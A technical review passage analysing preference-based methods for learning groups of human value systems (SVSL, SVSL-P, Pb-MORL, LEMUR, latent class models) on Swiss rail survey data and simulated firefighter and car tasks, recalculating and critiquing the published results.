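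Even the business result may reflect differences between trips more than differences between people. Each traveller answered all nine questions about a trip with one purpose. The same person might belong to the time group when travelling for work and the cost group when going shopping. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, accept that value systems depend on context and propose a way to learn them on that basis. Trip length could matter too. Travel times in the survey range from 2 to 389 minutes, according to Apollo, so people on long journeys probably saw larger differences in time and price. The distinction between types of people and types of trip matters for describing a society's values, though a railway company may not care about it.

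The groups also depend on how strictly SVSL enforces coherence. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues kept the penalty for incoherence small, they got groups of 166, 149 and 73 people. The first group weighted cost and comfort about equally, the second gave comfort the most weight, and the third gave cost the most. No group gave time the most weight, and 239 people were in groups that gave cost at least half the weight, compared with 38 before.

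### Latent class models

Transport researchers had a standard method for finding such groups long before SVSL. A latent class model assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden classes and that each class has its own coefficients, which say how much each minute, franc or change lowers a route's score. If class c makes up a share π_c of the population, the probability of everything that one person chose is

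Σ_c π_c × (probability that class c makes choice 1) × (probability that class c makes choice 2) × …

Fitting the model means finding the shares and coefficients that together make the recorded choices most probable. Software can do this directly or by expectation-maximization, as in an example from Apollo (2025) with the Swiss data.

SVSL places each person in a single group, whereas a latent class model gives each person a probability of belonging to each class. Suppose half the residents of a town are hurried and half are cautious, and one resident faces nine choices like the one between the direct street and the detour. If she takes the direct street five times, SVSL puts her in the hurried group and trains that group on all her choices, while a latent class model gives her a 77% probability of being hurried. If she takes it seven times, that probability rises to 99.8%, and the two methods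 hardly differ.

The difference matters most when there are no real groups. In the second town described at the start, every resident is indifferent between the two trips. If each resident chooses nine times, some will by chance take the street more often than not. SVSL would put them in one group, whose members took the street 64% of the time, and everyone else in another, whose members took it 36% of the time. Representativeness would rise from 0.50 to 0.64, and repeating the cycle would not undo the split. A latent class model with the same two groups would predict that residents repeat their previous choice 54% of the time. They actually repeat it half the time, so with enough residents the model would fit better if its two classes were identical.

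Latent class models can get stuck in poor solutions too. Choice Modelling Academy's *Latent class models* (2025), a set of training slides, recommends starting each class close to the best single set of coefficients and trying several starting points. Repeated fitting is practical because the models are small. Apollo's two-class model of the Swiss data has ten parameters and took about three seconds to fit. SVSL took 1.4 hours for two groups, though its developers had not optimised the code for speed.

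The slides suggest starting with two classes and adding more as long as the model remains interpretable and scores low on a criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises every extra parameter. With 3,492 choices, a parameter has to raise the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded choices) by about 4.1 to lower the BIC. A third class adds five parameters here, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 20. SVSL has no comparable test, only a Dunn-style score that the researchers did not follow.

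### The same travellers in two classes

Apollo (2025) gives the results of the two-class model for the same 388 people. Dividing one coefficient by another gives a price, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of travellers | 51% | 49% |
| Would pay to save an hour of travel | 16 francs | 44 francs |
| Would pay to avoid one change | 3.50 francs | 12.30 francs |
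| Would pay for a headway ten minutes shorter | 0.70 francs | 6.80 francs |

The standard errors on the value of an hour are about 2 francs for the first class and 10 for the second, so the classes almost certainly differ. The reported spread in SVSL's weights is only between training runs, so it doesn't show how much the weights would change with another sample of travellers. The prices are out of date because the survey is more than twenty years old. *SP survey 2025 on mode, route and departure time choices* (Schmid, Ruyssen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the value of travel time in Switzerland has risen since earlier surveys.

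Half of the travellers are in a class that is very sensitive to price, whereas SVSL put only a tenth of them in its cost group. The difference is partly due to the number of groups, but SVSL's comfort component is probably also responsible, because it may reflect some of the travellers' concern about price in the cases that the researchers left unlabelled. SVSL's weights therefore don't show that 90% of the travellers hardly care what a ticket costs.

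The classes differ in how decisive they are as well as in their priorities. If two routes are the same except that one has an extra change, people in class 1 pick the worse route about 6% of the time and people in class 2 about 35% of the time, even though people in class 2 would pay more to avoid a change. A latent class model can represent this because each class has its own coefficients, which can all be large or all be small. SVSL's weights must sum to one and apply to shared rewards, so SVSL can't scale down all the scores of an indecisive group. It can only give that group more weight on a value whose scores vary little, which would make the group appear to care about that value.

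Both methods link price sensitivity to not having a car. In a second model, Apollo (2025) lets class membership depend on commuting and car availability. Among people who weren't commuting, those without a car had a 55% probability of being in the price-sensitive class, compared with 41% for those with a car. SVSL's cost group also has a lower share of people with cars than average. The evidence is weak, though, because adding the two characteristics raised the log-likelihood by only 3.1, well short of the 8.2 needed to justify two more parameters under BIC, and the effect of commuting could easily be zero. The model doesn't include business or shopping trips, so it can't confirm SVSL's main findings about who is in each group.

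### When groups improve predictions

A model with groups usually fits repeated choices much better than a model without them, but it may be no better at predicting what a new person will do. Residents make the same choice twice in a row 64% of the time in the divided town and 50% of the time in the town where everyone is indifferent. Groups explain this difference, but the best prediction for a single choice by a stranger is 50% in both towns.

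Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, prove that the improvement in fit from letting preferences vary between people always splits into two parts: explaining why a person's choices resemble each other, and predicting single choices better. They fitted fourteen models with varying preferences to two datasets, and the first part accounted for more than 90% of the improvement in every case. In a dataset with a median of 23 choices per person, a model with continuously varying preferences assigned an average probability of 0.739 to the options that new people chose, compared with 0.778 for a model with the same preferences for everybody.

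They also show why a model with varying preferences can do worse. If it assumes the wrong kind of variation, fitting the similarity between a person's choices can distort its estimate of how much people differ, and may make it too high. SVSL could have a similar problem because it attributes all of a traveller's consistency to one of a few fixed sets of weights.

The models with varying preferences predicted clearly better when Hess and van Cranenburgh included a person's earlier choices as input. SVSL's groups are therefore more likely to help a taxi app that knows a passenger's past trips than a railway company estimating how many new customers would pay for a faster train. A fair comparison of SVSL with a latent class model would score both on held-out choices from the Swiss data.

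## Learning groups and policies together

SVSL returns groups, weights and a shared reward vector, but no policies. Then training a policy for each group on that group's weighted reward can fail even when the groups predict people's choices well, because a policy in training reaches situations that nobody was asked about.

### Where the comparisons run out

Suppose the residents have only compared trips along the town's streets, and the learned rewards reproduce all their answers. The market square is a shortcut full of pedestrians, but the reward network has no data on cars crossing it and happens to give it the same safety score as an empty road.

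| Trip | Promptness, safety | Score for hurried residents | Score for cautious residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct street | (−4, −3) | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| Detour | (−7, 0) | −4.9 | −2.1 |
| Square, learned reward | (−3, 0) | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| Square, true reward | (−3, −9) | −4.8 | −7.2 |

Representativeness is still perfect because no comparison involves the square, but both groups' cars would drive straight across it. Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it optimizes the policy for the highest reward, which favors any route that the network overrates.

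Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the kind of decline this would cause in *LEMUR*. They tested MORAL, a method that learns rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed while the policy trains. On a simulated hopping robot, its results peaked midway through training and then fell steadily. They attribute the decline to the fixed rewards. That is plausible, but MORAL also learns from demonstrations, while their own method learns from comparisons, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

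The usual remedy is online feedback, which means asking people for new comparisons while the policy trains. Once the car starts crossing the square, the new comparisons include those trips. Residents call them unsafe, and the reward network learns to rate them lower. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that online feedback encourages people to reflect on their values, but their experiments can't test this because their simulated agents have fixed preferences.

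### The steps of SVSL-P

SVSL-P, the 2026 extension of SVSL, combines grouping, online feedback and policy training:

1. SVSL runs on a fixed dataset until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85.
2. The agent acts in its environment. It picks one of the learned weightings at random and usually takes the action that its policy recommends for those weights, but sometimes takes a random action. It stores each step with the reward vector that the current network predicts.
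3. Every K steps, the algorithm selects new pairs of trajectories and shows them to a random set of people. They say which trajectory serves each value better and which one they prefer overall.
4. The algorithm reassigns people to the groups that fit them best and refits the weights and the shared rewards. It does this twice per session.
5. It recalculates the rewards of all stored steps with the updated network.
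6. After every step in the environment, whether or not there was a session, envelope Q-learning updates a policy network that takes the weights as an input.

The first step gives the agent a rough estimate of what people want, so the first questions are not about aimless behaviour. A model that scores 0.85 can still get about one comparison in seven wrong. At the end, all groups share one policy network, which takes a group's weights as input.

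Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also changed the term that pushes groups apart. SVSL used the divergence between the two most similar groups, while the new version adds up the divergences between all pairs of groups. They did this to make training smoother, but the algorithm can now reduce its loss by moving two distant groups further apart while two similar ones stay close together.

The algorithm merges near-duplicate groups. If the weights of two groups differ by less than 0.05 on every value, everyone in the smaller group joins the larger one. The algorithm can therefore end with fewer groups than the maximum, which SVSL never did in the train study.

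However, the rule depends on the scale of the rewards. Two groups with promptness weights of 0.5 and 0.4 would stay separate. If the network measured promptness in tenths of a time step, the same priorities would correspond to weights of about 0.09 and 0.06, and the algorithm would merge the groups. Merging groups whose choices rarely differ would avoid this problem.

### What changes from Pb-MORL

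SVSL-P takes its continuous questioning, its recalculation of stored rewards and its policy training from Pb-MORL. The table shows the main differences.

| | Pb-MORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random actions | Groups and rewards learned from a fixed dataset |
| Weights used while acting | Any in the whole range | Those of the learned groups |
| Who answers | One teacher | A random set of people |
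| Questions about each pair | Which is better under each of several given weightings | Which is better on each value, and which the person prefers overall |
| Result | A policy for any weighting | Groups of people, with a policy for each |

Drago and colleagues distinguish methods that ask people for preferences under given weights, methods that ask about one objective at a time, and methods that assume people answer under hidden weights of their own. SVSL-P combines the last two. It asks people for their preferences on single objectives and overall, and assumes the overall answers reflect each person's hidden weights. People can therefore answer from their own priorities, so a cautious resident doesn't have to imagine being in a hurry.

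This makes the questions easier to answer but less informative. Adikari and colleagues point out that an overall preference constrains only one weighted combination of the reward components. Without Pb-MORL's varied weightings, the relative scale of the rewards is harder to determine. Residents with different priorities disagree about different trade-offs, which provides some information about the scale, but the algorithm has to infer the residents' weights from the same answers.

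The paper is inconsistent about which weights the agent explores. In the main text and pseudocode, the agent draws them from the learned weightings. The settings are consistent with this, because the policy trains on the weights stored with each step instead of new random ones. But the end of the supplement says the current method "explores the whole simplex weight space with gaussian probability", where the simplex is the set of all possible weightings. This may refer to random noise around the groups' weights, or to the unused weightings that the algorithm keeps for groups without members. The paper does not explain the difference.

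If the policy has trained only on the groups' weights, it has to extrapolate to other weights, so its behaviour may be unreliable for anyone who falls between the groups. Refitting also changes the groups' weights during training, so the policy has to keep adapting to them. Exploring the whole range of weights would reduce both problems but bring back much of the training that SVSL-P is meant to avoid.

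### Asking about current behaviour

SVSL-P selects its questions with a technique from *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Earlier methods selected the pairs expected to be most informative, such as those on which several reward networks disagreed most. Researchers had noticed that these pairs often helped little more than random ones. To find out why, Hu and colleagues trained an agent to move across a square to a goal and plotted which parts of its experience the questions came from. Both the random pairs and the pairs chosen for disagreement came mostly from places that the current policy rarely visited. The answers improved the reward network in those places but had little effect on what the agent did.

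Their solution is to pick pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Half of the policy's training steps come from the same trajectories, where the reward network should be most accurate. In the experiments, a program answered the questions, as in most of this research. With equal numbers of questions, the full method clearly outperformed two earlier ones on six simulated locomotion tasks. It also did better on three robot-arm tasks, though those results varied more between runs. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the agent's whole history.

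The technique suits the problem of the market square, because people can be asked about a route as soon as the car starts to use it. But Hu and colleagues had one policy and one source of preferences, while SVSL-P has several of each. It selects people at random, so a cautious resident may be asked to compare two trips from the hurried group's policy. Her answers about safety help everyone, but her overall preference gives little information about the trips that her own group's car would make. The algorithm already assigns each person to a group, so it could show people more trips made under their own group's weights.

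A related problem is that the pseudocode draws a new weighting at every step instead of once per trip. Taken literally, this would make the car follow the hurried policy at one corner and the cautious policy at the next, so the recent trips would not show how either group's car drives. Keeping the same weights for a whole trip would fix this.

### How many questions SVSL-P asks

We can estimate the maximum number of questions from the published settings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used two simulated tasks, a firefighter task with two values and a car task with three.

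| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the environment | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Steps between sessions | 500 | 800 |
| Sessions | 400 | 250 |
| Pairs per session | 300 | 200 |
| People asked per session | 11 of 15 | 15 of 28 |
| Judged pairs in total | 1,320,000 | 750,000 |
| Judged pairs per person | 88,000 | about 26,800 |
| Labels per judged pair | 3 | 4 |

In a small test by Adikari and colleagues, two people each compared 200 pairs of video clips in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per pair. At nine seconds each, 88,000 pairs would take 220 hours, even if giving three labels took no longer than giving one. The initial fixed dataset adds only 100 comparisons of each kind per person.

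The number of different questions may be much lower. A firefighter trajectory lasts at most 50 steps, so the first session may have only ten complete trajectories, which form 45 different pairs. If SVSL-P compares whole trajectories and always uses the last ten, as Hu and colleagues usually do, every session is limited to 45 pairs. Without repeats, each person would then judge about 13,200 pairs, which is still far too many for a volunteer.

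Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that their algorithm, SVSL-P, "requires less intensive human feedback" than Pb-MORL because people answer only for themselves. This fairly describes the kind of question, but not the number of questions. With the settings they gave Pb-MORL in the firefighter task, its teacher would provide about 1.5 million labels, while SVSL-P would collect nearly 4 million in total, divided among 15 people. The researchers acknowledge that real-world applications will need fewer online questions.

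The algorithm may also discard most of the answers quickly. In the firefighter task, its memory for online answers holds 10,000 entries. If one person's judgement of one pair counts as one entry, each session adds 3,300, so the memory would contain only the last three sessions. Discarding old answers keeps the remaining ones relevant to current behaviour and would help if people changed their minds, but it wastes answers that people spent time giving.

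### Getting by with fewer questions

LEMUR, the method of Adikari and colleagues, needs far fewer questions than SVSL-P. It learns a separate reward network for each teacher and trains a set of policies that represent different compromises between the teachers. On a simulated running robot with two scripted teachers, it normally used 3,900 questions per teacher, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. The upper estimate for SVSL-P in the firefighter task is more than 300 times as high.

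Part of the saving comes from exploration before the first question. The agent explores without any feedback and earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the questions can cover varied behaviour. Without this phase, the agent learned faster at first but ended with worse results. All the policies also share one memory of past experience, and performance fell most when the researchers removed this sharing.

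Adikari and colleagues also tested which questions work best. With 300 questions per teacher, clips of 50 steps gave better final results than clips of 35 steps or a single step, although shorter clips led to faster learning early on. Choosing the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about, from a pool ten times as large, brought a consistent but small gain. Showing people more behaviour per question therefore seems to help more than choosing questions by uncertainty. Hu and colleagues get more training data from each answer by cutting every judged pair into 20 shorter pairs and giving them all the same label. This improved performance in most of their tests, but it assumes that the better trip is also better in each part, which is often false when the judgement depends on a single close pass.

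The two papers differ on how much the source of the questions matters. LEMUR performs well even though it takes its pairs from the exploration phase rather than from the policy's recent behaviour. Broad exploration may be a good substitute for questions about recent behaviour when the agent can reach most relevant situations early, but it is less likely to work when important situations arise only after the agent has learned some skill. Adikari and colleagues did not compare their approach with questions about recent behaviour, so their results don't settle the issue.

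The test with people shows that short sessions are feasible, but not that the method can discover what people value. Two of the paper's authors acted as the teachers, and each followed a written instruction to prefer either fast or calm movement. Each answered 200 questions, and the robot learned visibly different gaits from their answers.

LEMUR's approach would also be hard to scale to a whole society. Each person needs a separate reward network, so the number of questions grows with the population. LEMUR's experiments had at most four teachers. SVSL-P asks a fixed number of people per session. If the firefighter settings stayed the same and the society had 10,000 members instead of 15, each person would judge about 132 pairs online. It is unknown whether so few answers per person would keep the groups accurate.

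SVSL-P could save more labels by using its assumption that people share the meaning of each value. If they do, 11 people don't all need to say which of two trajectories is more professional. Collecting one answer per value for each pair, while still asking everyone for an overall preference, would cut the total in the firefighter task from 3.96 million labels to 1.56 million. Several people would still need to compare some pairs on each value to test the assumption.

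## Tests in two simulated societies

A method that predicts people's choices may still misdescribe their priorities, and this is hard to detect because nobody knows real people's true weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore tested SVSL-P in two simulations where they set the rewards and weights themselves. They compared it with SVSL, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and with Pb-MORL.

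### A burning building

Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) designed the first task to teach recruits, in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*. A firefighter has to put out a fire in a block of flats and get the occupants out. Osman and colleagues consulted members of the Catalan Fire Brigade and chose two values that often conflict. Professionalism means following procedure and limiting the danger to firefighters. Proximity means responding quickly to the community's needs, even at some risk. Many fire services in Ecuador have traditionally stressed self-sacrifice, while the Catalan brigade explicitly prioritises its firefighters' safety.

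A state records the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside, the firefighter's health, whether the equipment is ready and whether the firefighter knows the building. This makes 400 possible states. In the version that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used, the five actions earn these points for professionalism and proximity:

- Containing the fire lowers its intensity by one level and earns 0.8 and 0.2.
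- Attacking it aggressively lowers it by two levels and earns 0.6 and 0.7, or 0.3 and 0.7 if the equipment isn't ready.
- Preparing the equipment earns 0.5 and −0.1.
- Finding out about the building earns 1 and −0.5.
- Evacuating one person earns 1 for proximity and at most 1 for professionalism, with a deduction of 0.2 for each level of fire.

A pointless action, such as fighting a fire that is already out, costs a point on both values.

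These rules are simple enough that the best policies can be worked out by hand. The table is for a fire of intensity 3, with four people inside, unprepared equipment and no knowledge of the building.

| Policy | How it handles the fire | Other preparation | Professionalism | Proximity | Best for professionalism weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains it three times | Equipment and building | 7.8 | 4.0 | Above 0.71 |
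| 2 | Contains it twice, attacks once | Equipment and building | 7.6 | 4.5 | 0.36 to 0.71 |
| 3 | Contains it twice, attacks once | Equipment | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| 4 | Attacks twice | Equipment | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.08 to 0.23 |
| 5 | Attacks twice | None | 4.6 | 5.4 | Below 0.08 |

The reconstruction is probably right, because the researchers also found five such policies and reported the same hypervolume, 40.52.

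It also reveals two oddities. First, the task hardly rewards speed, although speed is central to what Osman and colleagues mean by proximity. Nothing gets worse with time in this version, and later rewards count in full, so anyone who gives professionalism any weight should put the fire out before evacuating anybody. Second, each evacuation earns 0.1 less for professionalism once the firefighter knows the building, although Osman and colleagues intended the opposite. Policies 1 and 2 therefore find out about the building only after three of the four occupants are out. With this term reversed, the hypervolume would be 40.61, so the experiments seem to have used the rule as printed. These oddities don't bias the comparison, because every method faces the same rewards, but they make the two scores a poor model of the brigade's values.

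### A car with three values

In the second task, a car drives through a grid of roads. It earns rewards for reaching its destination (achievement), respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy areas (comfort). Trips differ greatly in length, so the researchers used a discount factor of 0.99. They don't know the true front for this task, so in its place they used the 14 policies that envelope Q-learning found when trained on the true rewards.

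### How the simulated people answer

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained envelope Q-learning on the true rewards and tried 50 evenly spaced weightings. They kept one weighting for each policy on the resulting front, which gave 5 value systems for the firefighter task and 14 for the car task. They then created three simulated people for each firefighter value system, 15 in total, and two passengers for each car value system, 28 in total.

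Each person received 200 trajectories. Four fifths came from the policy for that person's own weights, with a 10% chance of a random action at every step. The rest came from a policy that acts at random. The person judged 200 random pairs of these trajectories overall and 200 for each value. The researchers used half of the judgements for training and the other half for testing. They ran each method ten times on the same data from different random starts, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the results would vary between societies.

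Many of the questions are easy and provide almost no information about anyone's priorities. In 32% of the pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), one trajectory comes from the person's policy and the other from the random policy, and the random one will usually be worse on every value. The best firefighter policies take six to nine steps, so about half of the trajectories from a person's own policy never deviate from it. If these all start in the same state, they are identical, and roughly one pair in six compares a trajectory with an exact copy. Any reward function gets such a pair right. Together, these two kinds of pairs would make up about half of the firefighter questions.

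The remaining pairs mostly compare one slip with another. No one in the fixed dataset compares their own policy with another group's, though that comparison would best separate the groups. This probably contributes to the low conciseness scores in both tasks.

The simulated people also fit the model's assumptions perfectly. They share one true reward vector, combine its components with linear weights and answer without error. Osman and colleagues, however, expect real stakeholders to have difficulty agreeing on what a value such as professionalism means in practice. The simulated people can also always choose between two trajectories or call them equal, a property decision theorists call completeness. Drago and colleagues note that even von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose utility theory relies on completeness, doubted that it holds. The tests can therefore show whether an algorithm recovers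 shared meanings and linear priorities when they exist, but not whether real people have them.

All the value systems within a task have the same number of followers, so the results do not show whether a small minority would keep its own group or be merged into a larger one.

### Giving Pb-MORL some groups

Mu and colleagues did not design Pb-MORL to sort people into groups, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted it to score it on the same measures. They took as many evenly spaced weightings as there were people, assigned each person to the one that best fitted their choices, and dropped the unused weightings. The supplement lists a maximum of 10 groups for the firefighter task instead of 15, but the weights plotted in the paper are multiples of 1/14, as they would be with 15 evenly spaced weightings.

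This is a reasonable adaptation, but it makes Pb-MORL's groups a by-product. The algorithm never adjusts their weights to people's choices, whereas SVSL and SVSL-P do so throughout training. In the firefighter task, the grid includes at least one suitable weighting for each of the five policies in the table, so Pb-MORL could have separated all five kinds of people if its rewards had been accurate.

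Pb-MORL also had some advantages. The researchers trained it for 250,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for SVSL-P, because SVSL-P starts from rewards and groups learned from the fixed dataset.

### Scores on held-out comparisons

The table gives averages over the ten runs. It lists coherence for professionalism and proximity in the firefighter task, and for achievement, safety and comfort in the car task.

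| Task and method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0.163 |
| Firefighters, Pb-MORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 0.067 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.049 |
| Car, SVSL | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.051 |
| Car, Pb-MORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 0.031 |
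| Car, SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 0.044 |

SVSL-P represents people best in both tasks. Its lead over Pb-MORL is clear for the firefighters, where the standard deviations are about 0.01. That lead may understate the difference, because if all the errors fall in the nontrivial half of the questions, SVSL-P gets about 6% of those wrong and Pb-MORL about 16%. In the car task the lead is only 0.018, which is small but about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from chance variation in training.

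The larger difference is in coherence, where Pb-MORL reproduces 75% of the safety judgements in the car task and SVSL-P reproduces 88%. Much of this gap arises because SVSL-P uses separate questions about each value, while Pb-MORL infers the values from comparisons under mixed weights. Comfort is hard for both methods. SVSL-P gets a quarter of the comfort judgements wrong even though everyone in the simulation means the same thing by comfort, so a low coherence score in a real society wouldn't prove that people disagree about what a value means.

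SVSL has the highest conciseness in both tasks because it finds few groups. It always found two groups among the firefighters, who had five value systems, and half of its car runs ended with a single group. In the train study, SVSL always used the maximum number of groups allowed, so the merging rule added in 2026 may explain the difference.

### Measuring the policies

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also scored the policies against the true rewards, because a good description of people's choices doesn't guarantee good policies. They used hypervolume, as in the Pb-MORL experiments, and maximum utility loss.

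The reference point for hypervolume in the firefighter task is (0, 0), so policy 2 alone covers a rectangle of 7.6 × 4.5 = 34.2, and all five policies cover 40.52. According to Adikari and colleagues, hypervolume is the only common measure that is always higher for a set of policies that dominates another. But its value is hard to interpret. Hayes and colleagues warn that adding one policy at the extreme end of the front can raise it a lot, even if nobody wants that policy.

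Hypervolume also depends on the choice of reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. With (0, 0), which the researchers used, policies 1 and 5 together reach 93% of the full front's hypervolume, so a set that lacks the three middle policies looks almost complete. With (4, 3), which is closer to the front, the same two policies reach only 62%.

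Maximum utility loss is the most that anyone could lose, whatever their weights, by choosing from the learned policies instead of the true front. If only policy 2 is available, someone who cares only about proximity loses the most. They get 4.5 points instead of 5.4, a loss of 0.9.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, connect this loss to a measure called the ε-indicator. It is the smallest ε for which every policy on the true front has a learned counterpart that is at most ε worse on any value. If the weights sum to one, nobody can lose more than ε. Reymond and colleagues point out that the measure requires knowing the true front and is very pessimistic, because a single missing policy gives a bad score to an otherwise perfect set.

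### One good policy as a benchmark

The first three rows below are benchmarks for the firefighter results, calculated from the reconstructed front. The other rows give averages for the policies of each method's groups.

| Set of policies | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|
| All five best policies | 40.52 | 0 |
| Policies 1 and 5 | 37.64 | 0.36 |
| Policy 2 alone | 34.20 | 0.90 |
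| SVSL-P's groups | 38.83 | 0.17 |
| Pb-MORL's groups | 31.39 | 1.24 |
| SVSL's groups | 0 | 46.65 |

SVSL-P does better on both measures than the two extreme policies together, so its groups provide some useful compromises. Pb-MORL's two to four groups do worse on average than policy 2 alone, so giving all these firefighters the same well-trained policy would have served them better. Grouping explains only part of Pb-MORL's weaker results. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues scored its policies for all 15 weightings on the grid, its hypervolume rose to 35.35 and its loss fell to 0.67, but SVSL-P's full set of candidates still did better, with 38.98 and 0.12.

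The car results are much closer. The table gives hypervolume in units of 100,000, first for all the candidate weightings and then for the groups only.

| Method | Hypervolume, all | Hypervolume, groups | Maximum loss, all | Maximum loss, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope Q-learning with true rewards | 1.233 | 1.233 | 0 | 0 |
| SVSL | 0.556 | 0.475 | 14.76 | 18.56 |
| Pb-MORL | 1.217 | 1.191 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
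| SVSL-P | 1.197 | 1.175 | 1.15 | 1.52 |

The researchers emphasise that SVSL-P's groups had a lower maximum loss than Pb-MORL's even though there were fewer of them. But the difference is 0.26 and its standard error is about 0.29, so it could easily be due to chance. Pb-MORL has a slightly higher hypervolume, and for the full sets of policies that difference is about three standard errors. Neither method is clearly better at driving the car. SVSL-P gets similar results with fewer groups, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a short description.

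### Why SVSL's policies failed

SVSL's firefighter policies are far worse than you would expect from its other scores. Its rewards predicted 91.5% of the held-out choices, almost as many as Pb-MORL's, but the policies trained on them lost more than 45 points. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and no action loses more than a point, so the firefighter must have taken pointless actions in about 40 steps of a typical run.

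The researchers conclude that SVSL's rewards did not generalise to the task, but they don't explain why. One plausible explanation is that good trajectories are short. If the network gives a pointless action a reward of 0.2, repeating it 40 times earns 8 points, about as much as the best policy earns by saving everybody. The fixed comparisons may contain too few of these loops to correct the error. With online feedback, the loops would appear among the recent trajectories, and people would reject them.

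This is the clearest evidence in either task that rewards can predict choices well and still be unsafe to optimise. It is weaker evidence that online feedback fixes this, because SVSL also had much less data and training. SVSL learned from 100 comparisons of each kind per person, whereas SVSL-P could collect up to 88,000 more judged pairs from each firefighter. According to the published settings, SVSL trained its rewards for roughly 600 gradient steps, spread over a pool of five candidate solutions, while SVSL-P trained for at least 2,400 in its online phase alone. A fairer test would give SVSL as many comparisons and training steps as SVSL-P, but draw its trajectories from a fixed set.

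### A different score, a different winner

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use their Ray-Turi-style score, (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), to confirm that SVSL-P best balances representativeness and conciseness. The table compares the printed scores with scores calculated by applying the same formula to the averages. The last column leaves out the added 1, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did in 2025, which gives conciseness more influence. Lower scores are better throughout.

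| Task and method | Printed score | Recalculated from averages | Without the added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.52 |
| Firefighters, Pb-MORL | 0.074 | 0.073 | 1.16 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Car, SVSL | 0.139 | 0.218 | 4.49 |
| Car, Pb-MORL | 0.130 | 0.107 | 3.55 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 0.088 | 0.088 | 2.09 |

Without the added 1, SVSL scores best on the firefighter task and SVSL-P still scores best on the car task. SVSL's lead on the firefighter task is not secure, because the average of ten ratios can differ from the ratio of two averages, especially when conciseness is close to zero. If SVSL-P's conciseness were one standard deviation higher, at 0.065, its score would improve from 0.65 to 0.49, putting it ahead of SVSL.

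The ranking therefore depends on how much conciseness should count, which the researchers decided without testing alternatives. Someone who wants the shortest useful summary of the firefighters could reasonably prefer SVSL's two distinct groups. Neither score takes the policies into account, so an algorithm can rank first even if its groups' policies leave people in a burning building.

The conference paper and the extended version print the same figures for the cars, and two of the scores don't match the averages. Pb-MORL's score of 0.130 is impossible if the other figures are right. Conciseness can't be negative, so the score can't exceed 1 − representativeness, which averages 0.110. The SVSL mismatch may come from the runs that ended with one group, where conciseness is undefined. Setting it to 1 in those runs would halve their scores and could lower the average to about 0.139. The three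 methods rank in the same order whether the scores are the printed ones or calculated from the averages.

### Fourteen value systems in five groups

In the car task, SVSL-P used four to six groups to describe people with 14 different sets of weights, so a typical group combined about three sets. The limit was 15 groups, enough for each set to have its own.

For driving the car, this looks like useful compression. Limiting the choice from all of SVSL-P's candidate policies to those of its groups raises the maximum loss from 1.15 to 1.52, so most of the loss would remain even if passengers could choose from every candidate. The loss is also small relative to the task, since the reference front has the same hypervolume as a cube with sides of about 50 points.

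It is harder to tell whether the groups describe the society well. SVSL-P's two most similar groups disagree on only 4.4% of the test pairs, so splitting the groups further would change few of the predicted answers. But most test pairs involve little conflict between values, and people who agree on them might disagree sharply when values do conflict. Pb-MORL used more groups and represented people slightly less well, so using more groups doesn't always capture more of the diversity. The rewards may be part of the problem, since no set of weights can make up for a comfort component that is wrong a quarter of the time.

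The simulation could have settled much of this, because the researchers know which people share a value system. They could report how often those people end up in the same group. They could also score the 14 true weightings with the true rewards merged into five groups, which would show how much merging alone reduces representativeness. A run with a single group would show how much having several groups helps. In the train study, a single group matched 80.7% of choices, and the figure might be higher in the simulations because their questions are easy.

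### Groups without a policy of their own

In the firefighter task, SVSL-P produced four or five groups, close to the true number of value systems. But on average only 47.1% of its groups had a policy exactly on the true front, compared with 40.8% of Pb-MORL's. This is about two groups per run for SVSL-P and one for Pb-MORL.

This test is strict enough that a policy can fail it by a small margin. Suppose a firefighter follows policy 2 but finds out about the building before evacuating anyone. Because of the reversed term in the reward, the total for professionalism falls from 7.6 to 7.3, and the policy is no longer on the Pareto front. Someone who weights the two values equally would lose only 0.15 points, and Osman and colleagues would presumably consider finding out about the building first to be more professional. SVSL-P's maximum loss of 0.17 suggests that most of its misses were about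 this size.

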